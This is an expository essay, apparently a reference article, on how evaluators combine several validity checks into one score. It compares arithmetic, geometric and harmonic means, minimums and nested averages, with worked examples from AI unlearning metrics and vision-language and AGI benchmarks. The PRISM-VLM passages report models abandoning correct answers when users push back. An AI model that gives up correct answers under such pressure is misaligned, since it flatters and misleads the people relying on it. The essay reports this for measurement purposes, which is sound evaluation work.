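# Combining many validity checks into one score: averages, minimums, profiles and the information lost

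## Validity checks and why they are combined

A composite score is one number that an evaluator computes from several separate results, such as a school grade average or the total that ranks a university in a league table. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) often use composite scores. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, may span dozens of tasks but give each system a single figure on a public leaderboard. To judge whether a benchmark or metric is itself any good, researchers may also run several checks on it and average the results.

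The separate results are called component scores, and the formula that combines them into a total is called the aggregation rule. Common rules include the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the minimum, and the pass-or-fail gate, a condition that a candidate must meet before anything else counts. An evaluator can also skip the total and report a profile, which shows all the component scores side by side. Choosing among these options requires some idea of what the component scores are evidence for, which is a question about validity.

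### What validity is a property of

Measurement theorists mostly use "validity" to mean how well evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score, although people often call the test itself valid. Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, wrote that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean. Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise held that validation applies to a proposed interpretation or use. A rival view locates validity in the instrument, for instance in a causal link between the attribute and the reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as complementary and adapt Kane's approach to AI benchmarks in four steps. The researcher states the conclusion to draw from the score, lists the conditions that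 conclusion depends on, looks for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

One of their examples is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original collection procedure and ran well-known models on it. The models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same. An ImageNet score is therefore fairly good evidence that one model classifies images better than another, but poor evidence of the error rate to expect on new photographs. Whether ImageNet is valid depends on which of these conclusions someone wants to draw.

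According to Messick, an interpretation can fail because the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the attribute it should capture, or because it is too broad and something irrelevant affects the scores. For example, poor readers who know the science score too low on a science exam written in difficult prose, and candidates who already know a reading passage by heart score too high on a test that uses it. The second fault also occurs in AI evaluations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes contamination, where benchmark items appear in a model's training data and the model can score well from memory.

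### The usual kinds of check

A validity check tests whether a measure does what its makers say it does. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, illustrate the main kinds with an invented task, in which a language model reads open-ended survey answers and labels how safe people feel in their neighbourhood. The labels have content validity if they cover everything in the researchers' definition, which might include traffic and pavements as well as crime. They have convergent validity if they agree with an accepted measure of the same concept, such as the researchers' own labels. To check discriminant validity, the researchers would feed in answers that are gloomy about the neighbourhood but raise no safety concern, to see whether the model is labelling gloom rather than safety. The labels have predictive validity if they correlate with outside facts they ought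 to track, such as working street lamps.

The last two of the usual checks are reliability and robustness. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree closely, and robust if its readings stay the same under changes that shouldn't affect them. Robustness gets a lot of attention in AI, with some reason. Kearns cites several studies in which a paraphrase, or a change of names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed benchmark results.

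*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a work on language-model benchmarks, treats the convergent and discriminant checks as two halves of one requirement, that results should correlate with tests of similar things and only with those. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They compared benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and -1 when the orders are opposite. One of their targets was the accuracy score of BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. This makes sense, since a model may answer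 "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

BBQ accuracy could be perfectly repeatable and still have this fault. The basic reason for running several checks is that each is sensitive to a different kind of error. Messick argued that validity cannot rest on any one form of evidence, but also that it does not require any particular form. Where a study is impossible, perhaps because the sample is too small, other evidence can be given more weight. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing an image from Kane, compare the steps from score to conclusion to the spans of a bridge, where a single failing span may invalidate the conclusion even if the others stand. This is compatible with Messick's position because he lets strong evidence make up for a check that nobody could run, not for one that failed. Some aggregation rules, however, let strong evidence cancel out a failed check.

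In practice many researchers stop at one check. Desai, Card and Jacobs searched eight flagship social science journals for papers that prompt a language model to produce measurements, for example by labelling social media posts as offensive. They found 27 papers with 50 measuring tasks. The papers report no validation for 8 tasks, checks of only one aspect of validity for 28, and checks of two or more for 14. Convergent validity was the most common, checked in 39 tasks, but the comparison sometimes used little data. In one case the human-labelled sample was 50 posts out of 68,000. In 8 tasks researchers compared the model's output with that of an off-the-shelf tool, which they had mostly not validated for the job either. Twenty-seven papers is a small number, though the reviewers meant to include every such paper from those journals. Most of this work does not yet face the problem of combining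 checks, which will arise once researchers take the reviewers' advice and run several.

### Measures and systems

Evaluators score both measures (such as benchmarks, metrics, and prompts that turn text into labels) and the AI systems tested with them, using much the same vocabulary for both. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the benchmark to an intelligence test and the model to the person who takes it. Kearns objects that AI researchers blur this distinction when they report benchmark results as capabilities, for example by describing a good score on one set of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning".

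A system's component scores often describe separate qualities, such as accuracy and speed, and a buyer may reasonably give up some of one for more of the other. A measure's component scores are all evidence about a single claim, that its readings mean what its makers say they mean, so it is much less clear what anyone gains by trading one piece of evidence against another in a combined score.

### OpenUnlearning: three checks on twelve metrics

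*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested both unlearning methods and the metrics used to detect whether a model has forgotten anything. Unlearning means making a trained language model forget chosen training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. The paper tested the metrics before comparing the methods. Forgetting is hard to detect because a model can fail to state a fact that is still stored in its weights. Doshi and Stickland, whom the paper cites, found that just rewording the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

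The test material came from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from TOFU. The model was the small Llama 3.2 1B, and the facts to forget were 400 pairs, a tenth of the set. Dorna and colleagues normalised all 12 metrics, which means they rescaled them to a common range, here 0 to 1.

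Extraction Strength depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Exact Memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reproduces. Probability is the model's confidence in the answer, and ROUGE is the overlap between the model's answer and the true one. Probability and ROUGE both have variants for paraphrases, and Jailbreak ROUGE adds a prompt that encourages the model to answer. Truth Ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar but wrong one. The last four metrics are membership inference attacks (MIA), which use the model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data.

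The first check, faithfulness, measures how well a metric separates models trained on a set of facts from models that were not. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 of each. The first group was trained on the 400 facts, written as questions and answers, as paraphrases or as biographies. The second group was trained on none of the facts, though some of its models were trained on similar material, such as wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting the format of the training text. The faithfulness score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the metric gives a random model from the first group a higher value than a random model from the second. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. ROUGE reached 0.79, so it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

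The two stability checks use a separate set of roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20 percent of their general usefulness. For each metric, they also excluded models that still showed the knowledge according to that metric, using a cut-off from the faithfulness check. This leaves usable models that appear to have forgotten the knowledge, which are the cases where a metric's result matters. Because the second exclusion depends on the metric, the 12 metrics are tested on somewhat different sets of models, and their stability scores are a little less comparable than they look.

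Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, here 4 bits each, to save memory. Because it adds no knowledge to the model, a jump in a metric's value after quantisation suggests that the model already held the facts and the first measurement was wrong. The check compares the values before and after quantisation. A rise lowers the metric's score, and a fall cannot raise the score above its maximum of 1.

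For relearning, Dorna and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the 400 facts again, for a single pass. Any model will learn something from this, so they used models that had never seen the facts as a baseline. The score is the baseline's gain on the metric divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1. If the baseline rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model by 0.4, the score is 0.5. This means the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge before retraining, and the metric had missed it.

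Dorna and colleagues report the following component scores, with their composite score in the last column.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
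| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MIA, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| MIA, MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| MIA, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MIA, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

They combined the scores in two stages, using the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lowest value. They first combined the quantisation and relearning scores into a robustness score, then combined that with faithfulness. Faithfulness therefore carries half the weight, and quantisation and relearning carry a quarter each.

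Before choosing a formula, Dorna and colleagues left out a further check, probing, which tries to read the facts out of one of the model's inner layers. They excluded it because it showed so little difference between the metrics. Eleven scored 0.99 or 1.0 on it, and MinK++ scored 0.83. They call faithfulness and robustness minimal requirements and say that the list may be incomplete. The results come from one small model and one benchmark.

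Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the design. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies the same checks and the same mean to 20 metrics, of which a new one, UDS, ranks first. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the faithfulness and robustness checks to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It too normalises the metrics to a scale from 0 to 1, and this step also aligns their directions, because a high value on one metric can mean the opposite of a high value on another.

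### Why people want one number

It is hard to choose a metric from thirty-six component scores when no metric in the table is best on all three checks. Dorna and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tuned the unlearning methods. They allowed each method 27 trials and chose the best one by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a usefulness score. Leaderboards also need a rule for ranking candidates with mixed results.

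Funders and outside observers want to follow progress over time, which is easiest with a single line on a chart. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted shared tasks with hidden test data to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. Such an agency can use a figure like the ImageNet error rate, which fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. Developers also combine criteria for a technical reason, which is to train systems. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more reward, and its standard form needs one reward value at a time, so a developer with several criteria has to merge them before training starts.

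A composite score can hide a failed check. Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability both have a composite score of 0.73, although Truth Ratio is the most faithful of the 12 metrics and Paraphrased Probability is the least. Under relearning, Truth Ratio scores 0.43, nearly the worst, while Paraphrased Probability scores 0.98, the best. An auditor who expects people to retrain a released model on the deleted text has good reason to care which of the two was used to judge the text "forgotten", but the composite score doesn't distinguish them.

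## How each rule treats one weak score

The rules differ mainly in how far one weak score pulls down the combined score. For the common averages, a single parameter, p, controls this. Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability tie at 0.73 under the formula Dorna and colleagues chose, but the minimum would separate them, at 0.43 against 0.60.

### The power mean

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to one family, the power mean. For n component scores x_1 to x_n, all above zero, its formula is:

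M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

The power mean M_p raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root of that average. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. With p = -1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, so mathematicians define M_0 as that limit. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smallest score dominates the sum and M_p approaches the minimum.

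M_p never falls when p rises. For any set of scores, therefore:

minimum ≤ harmonic mean ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean

All four are equal only if the scores are all the same. Two scores, a and b, show why the order holds. The square (√a - √b)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab), so the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean. Applying the same inequality to 1/a and 1/b shows that the harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean.

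The choice of mean hardly matters unless a score is well below the others. When the scores are close together, the gap between M_p and the arithmetic mean is roughly (1 - p) times the variance of the scores, divided by twice their average. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have an arithmetic mean of 0.700, a geometric mean of 0.695 and a harmonic mean of 0.690.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives an extreme case. Hendrycks and colleagues had scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities and taken the arithmetic mean, with 100 percent representing a well-educated adult. Fourati recalculated the totals for other values of p. GPT-5 scores 58 percent at p = 1 (the arithmetic mean), 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and about 0 at p = -1 (the harmonic mean). Both models had scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero reduces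 a geometric or harmonic mean to zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 percent only because Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth.

Fourati describes the arithmetic mean as strongly compensatory, meaning that a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, and the harmonic mean as strongly non-compensatory. The second label is a little too strong, because a harmonic mean still allows some compensation unless a score is zero. The increase in other scores needed to offset a low one can be calculated.

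### Exchange rates between strong and weak scores

A small increase in one component score x_i raises the total M_p by (1/n)(M_p/x_i)^(1-p) per unit of improvement, which is the derivative of the power mean with respect to x_i. At p = 1 the exponent is zero, so every component counts for 1/n. When p is below 1, a component below the current total counts for more than 1/n and a component above it counts for less.

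Dividing the expression for component i by the one for component j gives the exchange rate. A small gain on i is worth (x_j/x_i)^(1-p) times the same gain on j. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) derives a more general version for indices that combine components such as income, health and education. It also multiplies the rate by w_i/w_j, if the components have weights, and by a factor that depends on how the researcher rescaled each component. The exchange rate in the original units therefore depends on normalisation as well as on p.

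With scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the ratio x_j/x_i is 3. Under the arithmetic mean, a small gain in the weak score raises the total as much as an equal gain in the strong one. It raises the total 3 times as much under the geometric mean and 9 times as much under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, the trade-off rate is unbounded because raising the strong score doesn't change the total. A one percent fall in one score roughly cancels a one percent rise in another under the geometric mean, whatever their levels.

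These rates hold for small changes, but larger ones show the same pattern. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 increases it to 0.64, whereas raising one of the 0.9s to 1 increases it only to 0.55, and raising both increases it only to 0.56. The arithmetic mean rises by 0.03 when any of the three scores rises by 0.1.

A harmonic mean with equal weights on paper can weight its components very unequally in practice. In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) calculate the effective weights for their benchmark of 42 small vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They combine seven component scores by harmonic mean. Each component's effective weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its score, so lower scores count more. The component that measures whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user pushes back has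 an average effective weight of 0.26 across the models, nearly double its nominal 1/7. Park and Kim regard this as an intended penalty for bottlenecks.

One low score almost entirely determines Gemma-3-4B's composite score. The model scored 0.011 for sticking to its answer, and by Park and Kim's formula this component has about 99 percent of the effective weight. The model's composite score is 0.065, the lowest of the 42, although the arithmetic mean of the same seven scores is 0.38.

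Gemma's 0.011 also depends heavily on how failure is defined. Most of its failures came when the user asked it to think again or expressed doubt, before suggesting a wrong answer. When Park and Kim counted only cases where a model adopted the wrong answer the user suggested, Gemma's score rose to 0.88. They treat this as an upper bound, because a model that abandons its answer earlier never receives the suggestion. Putting 0.88 into the formula raises the composite score from 0.065 to about 0.34. A steep exchange rate draws attention to the weakest component but also makes the total very sensitive to any fault in how that component was defined.

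### Which differences each rule erases

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) defend the harmonic mean in *ATLAS*, a benchmark of how well language models handle long inputs. They give the example of a model that scores 90, 90 and 30. Its arithmetic mean is 70, the same as that of a model that scores 70 on everything. Its harmonic mean is 54 (the paper misprints this as 50.6), while the balanced model's is still 70.

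However, the harmonic mean can also give different profiles the same total. The uneven model (90/90/30) and a model that scores 54 on everything both get 54, though the first is far better on two of the three components. For each rule, the table lists the total for 90/90/30, another profile with exactly the same total, and the exchange rate between scores of 30 and 90.

| Rule | Total for 90/90/30 | Another profile with this total | Exchange rate, 30 against 90 |
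|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70/70/70 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 100/81/30 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 54 | 54/54/54 | 9 |
| Minimum | 30 | 30/30/30 | unbounded |

Each of these rules gives many different profiles the same combined score, so choosing a rule means choosing which differences to lose. The arithmetic mean gives an even profile and an uneven one the same result if their scores have the same sum. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so 30/30/30 and 100/100/30 both come out as 30. The geometric and harmonic means fall between these two. They let high scores offset a weak one, but the high scores must be higher than the arithmetic mean would require.

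With equal weights, all four rules also hide which component was weak. Three of the models that Park and Kim tested have almost the same composite score: Qwen3-VL-2B with 0.569, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 0.570 and GPT-4.1 mini with 0.576. Their scores for sticking to a correct answer under pressure are 0.890, 0.314 and 0.357. Another rule would not separate the models much better, because their arithmetic means are 0.63, 0.64 and 0.62, their geometric means are all about 0.60, and their minimums are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.36.

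The three models have similar sets of scores, but for different components. Qwen scores lowest on answering several questions about an image at once, and the other two score lowest under pressure. Someone building a customer service assistant may care a great deal about this difference, but no value of p will show it. The evaluator would need to weight the components unequally or look at the profile.

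### One failure among many checks

The effect of a weak score also depends on how many other scores there are. Suppose a measure scores 0.1 on one validity check and 1 on all the others. With n checks, the harmonic mean is n/(n + 9), which rises towards 1 as n grows.

| Rule | 3 checks | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
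| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The harmonic mean is known for exposing weak components. It does so with three checks, but with a hundred it too hides a single failure. If one check scores 0.1 and the rest score 1, the total reaches 0.9 with 9 checks under the arithmetic mean, 22 under the geometric mean and 81 under the harmonic mean. A power mean with an exponent p below the harmonic mean's -1 delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. At p = -5, the total is 0.16 with 10 checks and 0.25 with 100. Only the minimum stays at 0.1. However, a score of exactly zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too, however many other checks there are.

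A power mean depends on the share of checks that fail, so ten failures in a hundred give the same result as one in ten. This is reasonable if the checks resemble exam questions, where one wrong answer in a hundred matters little, but much less so if every check tests a condition that the conclusion requires. For example, a metric that cannot distinguish trained models from untrained ones does not become more useful by passing another 90 stability checks.

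Dilution also makes totals from different evaluations hard to compare. A harmonic mean of 0.92 over a hundred checks may include a worse failure than one of 0.6 over three checks. To interpret a total, a reader needs at least the number of checks.

### The 12 unlearning metrics re-scored

Dorna and colleagues use only three checks per metric, so dilution is a small problem and the choice of rule matters more. The next table shows totals recalculated from their rounded component scores, with each metric's rank in brackets. The nested harmonic mean is their published two-stage composite score. The rules in the other columns treat the three checks equally.

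| Metric | Arithmetic | Geometric | Nested harmonic | Flat harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.85 (1) | 0.84 (1) | 0.85 (1) | 0.83 (1) | 0.68 (1) |
| Exact Memorisation | 0.80 (2) | 0.79 (2) | 0.80 (2) | 0.77 (2) | 0.59 (4) |
| Truth Ratio | 0.77 (3) | 0.72 (4) | 0.73 (3=) | 0.67 (7) | 0.43 (11) |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.76 (4) | 0.75 (3) | 0.73 (3=) | 0.73 (3) | 0.60 (2=) |
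| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.76 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.72 (5=) | 0.68 (5) | 0.45 (9=) |
| Probability | 0.71 (8) | 0.70 (7) | 0.72 (5=) | 0.70 (4) | 0.60 (2=) |
| MIA, ZLib | 0.69 (9) | 0.67 (9) | 0.71 (7) | 0.66 (8) | 0.56 (5) |
| ROUGE | 0.73 (6) | 0.71 (6) | 0.70 (8) | 0.68 (6) | 0.48 (6=) |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.71 (7) | 0.68 (8) | 0.69 (9) | 0.65 (9) | 0.45 (9=) |
| MIA, MinK | 0.66 (10=) | 0.63 (10=) | 0.67 (10) | 0.61 (10=) | 0.48 (6=) |
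| MIA, LOSS | 0.66 (10=) | 0.63 (10=) | 0.66 (11) | 0.61 (10=) | 0.48 (6=) |
| MIA, MinK++ | 0.61 (12) | 0.58 (12) | 0.61 (12) | 0.56 (12) | 0.40 (12) |

Extraction Strength ranks first and MinK++ last under every rule, so the choice of rule doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best metric. Truth Ratio, which scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.43, changes rank the most. It is third by arithmetic mean, joint third in the published ranking, seventh by flat harmonic mean and eleventh by minimum. Probability rises from eighth by arithmetic mean to joint second by minimum, because none of its scores (0.82, 0.60 and 0.70) is very low.

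Rounding in the component scores could change some of the ranks. Truth Ratio leads Paraphrased Probability by only 0.003 on the arithmetic mean, and the metrics in fifth to seventh place on the flat harmonic mean are within 0.007 of each other. However, rounding could not raise Truth Ratio above eleventh place on the minimum.

If one metric scores at least as well as another on all three checks, no rule in the table should rank it lower, apart from rounding. This settles 12 of the 66 pairs. MinK and LOSS have identical rounded scores. In the other 53 pairs, each metric beats the other on some check, so their order may depend on the rule.

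A pass-or-fail gate on every check works much like the minimum. If an auditor requires at least 0.5 on each check, five metrics pass: Extraction Strength, Exact Memorisation, Paraphrased Probability, Probability and ZLib. Truth Ratio fails despite scoring 0.95 for faithfulness.

Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a high total would require strong performance on every part. They wanted to avoid rewarding a metric that always returns the same value, which would be robust but useless. But the harmonic mean penalises a weak result only if its score is low, and a constant metric would still score 0.5 on faithfulness, the same as random guessing, even though it cannot separate trained models from untrained ones. If it counts as fully robust, with 1 on both stability checks, its nested harmonic mean is 0.67, level with MinK and above MinK++. Its flat harmonic mean is 0.75, which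 would put it third.

### Nested and flat averages

Nesting means averaging the checks within groups and then averaging the group results. If both stages use the same p, the result is a weighted power mean in which each check's weight is the product of its shares at the two stages. This produces the published weights of 1/2 for faithfulness and 1/4 for each stability check, whereas a flat mean gives all three checks a weight of 1/3.

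Nesting gives more weight to Truth Ratio's best score and less to its worst, which raises its harmonic mean from 0.67 to 0.73. Paraphrased Probability, with a mediocre 0.71 for faithfulness and 0.98 for relearning, stays at 0.73, so its clear lead becomes a tie. Nesting changes Truth Ratio's rank by about four places, as much as switching from the arithmetic to the flat harmonic mean does.

Other groupings are defensible. An auditor who mainly fears that people will retrain the model could give relearning half of the total and split the other half between faithfulness and quantisation. With the same component scores and the same p, Truth Ratio would then rank tenth, with 0.59, and Paraphrased Probability would rank second, with 0.78 against 0.79 for Extraction Strength.

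Nesting can also let a check change the order of two metrics that score the same on it. Truth Ratio and Paraphrased Probability both scored 1.0 on the probing check, which Dorna and colleagues left out. Adding it to a flat harmonic mean would raise both totals and leave Paraphrased Probability ahead, by 0.78 to 0.73. Adding it to the stability group would reduce the weights of quantisation and relearning to 1/6 each and leave faithfulness at 1/2, which would put Truth Ratio ahead by 0.79 to 0.76. This effect on the order was a better reason to omit probing than the little information it added.

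Adding more layers can make the weights very uneven. To compare unlearning methods, Dorna and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three scores: memorisation, privacy and utility. The first two each combine four metrics, so each of those metrics has a nominal weight of 1/12. Utility is the harmonic mean of a fluency score and a general score that combines nine metrics, so fluency gets 1/6 and each of the nine gets 1/54. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose these weights directly, since they follow from how many metrics happened to be in each group.

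Grouping the checks differently doesn't change the minimum, because the lowest of the group minimums is the lowest score overall. Running the same check twice doesn't change it either.

Evaluators can also use a different rule at each stage, so the name of the final rule may mislead. *ATLAS*, by Huang and colleagues, takes the arithmetic mean within each of three categories and then the harmonic mean of the three category scores. Retrieval is one of three components in the first category. A model with 0 for retrieval and 100 for everything else would get 66.7 in that category and 85.7 overall, whereas a harmonic mean taken directly over all the components would give it 0. The harmonic mean in *ATLAS* penalises imbalance between categories, but it penalises imbalance within a category only if that lowers the category's average. In the tests with inputs of up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scored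 98 for learning from examples in the input and 31 for question answering, which are in the same category. The arithmetic mean of those two scores is 64, and the harmonic mean would be 47.

Mixing rules can be a deliberate choice. Decancq and Lugo suggest it for well-being indices because there is no reason to expect health to substitute for education as well as it substitutes for income. A researcher can use a high p within a group of components that replace each other easily and a lower p between groups. For *ATLAS*, this would mean that good reasoning can make up for poor retrieval point for point, while each further point lost on basic skills takes a larger gain on realistic tasks to offset. That is a claim about long-context models, and it needs its own evidence.

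## The case for the arithmetic mean

The arithmetic mean treats components as substitutes in the simplest way, with a point gained on one counting as much as a point gained on any other, at every level. Sometimes the points really are worth the same. If a company gives a model ten kinds of task in equal numbers, and every success saves the same amount of money, the total saving is proportional to the arithmetic mean of the ten success rates, not the harmonic mean.

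The case for the mean fails when successes are valuable only together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. The single-attempt score suits a user who benefits from each right answer separately, but someone building an unattended process that breaks at the first error needs a measure closer to the consistency score.

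### Practical advantages

An arithmetic mean is easy to audit because anyone can recompute it, and the difference between two overall scores splits exactly into contributions from the components. A zero on one component removes only that component's share of the overall score, so the evaluator doesn't need a floor constant, such as the one millionth that Fourati put in place of GPT-5's zero. Progress on any component raises the mean, whereas the minimum stays the same unless the weakest component improves.

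The arithmetic mean also reduces noise. Suppose a measure's true scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the arithmetic mean is 0.05/√3, or about 0.03. The error in the harmonic mean is about 0.055, larger than in any single reading, because the harmonic mean magnifies errors in the low score. The minimum has an error of about 0.05, since it uses only one reading.

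The minimum is also biased downward when scores are close together, because it tends to select a reading that error has lowered. If three checks all have a true score of 0.7 and normally distributed errors with the same spread, the lowest reading averages about 0.66. With ten such checks, it averages about 0.62. The arithmetic mean averages 0.70 in both cases.

A plain average is also easy to maintain, because the formula can stay the same when the tests change. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averaged 10 benchmarks. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, that version replaced three tests that the leading models had largely mastered. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed nine tests in four groups. Totals from different versions are not comparable,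 however.

### Dawes on equal weights

A plain average gives every component the same weight, though some may deserve more than others. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that this matters less than people expect. The studies he reviewed predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several scores. He compared human judges with regression, which fits the weights to past data, and with a sum that weights every score equally. Dawes wrote that equal weighting of incomparable scores would be nonsensical, so the scores must first be standardised to the same average and spread.

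The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. The regression column shows how fitted weights did on cases not used to fit them, and the last column shows the best any weights could have done with hindsight.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
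| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression for both groups of students. Regression did best for the patients, where it had 861 cases and 11 scores to weight, compared with 90 cases and 10 scores for the Illinois students. According to Dawes, regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per score to match equal weights, because with fewer cases it fits too much chance variation.

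People who combine validity checks rarely have enough data to fit weights. Dorna and colleagues had 12 metrics, three checks, and no outside measure of a metric's true quality to fit the weights to. Dawes recommended simple sums for this situation too, provided the evaluator knows whether a high or low value is better for each score.

His explanation is that weights near the best ones produce almost the same predictions. He called this a flat maximum. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even if X and Y are unrelated, and at 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the signs. On average, these did at least as well as the human judges in every row of the table.

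The flat maximum depends on the scores not being negatively correlated. AI benchmarks often meet this condition easily. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, reports that a single component accounts for 90 percent of the variation across five benchmarks. Validity checks may not meet the condition, since faithfulness and relearning scores correlate at about -0.4 across the 12 unlearning metrics. That negative correlation is entirely due to one metric, Paraphrased Probability, which is worst on one check and best on the other. The correlation is one reason regrouping the checks could move Truth Ratio from joint third to tenth.

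Equal weights can also settle a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates. The policymakers named three criteria (stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders) but could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. Equal weighting still favored harm over stopping effectiveness, because the experts' ratings for the two kinds of harm were almost the same, so harm in effect got about two thirds of the weight.

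Dawes provides strong evidence about weights but little about whether to use a sum rather than a harmonic mean or minimum, because almost all the formulas he compared were sums. He also measured success by correlation, which shows how well a formula ranks candidates but not whether it identifies which ones are good enough.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of test results, and gives each 10 points out of 100.

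| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
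| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |
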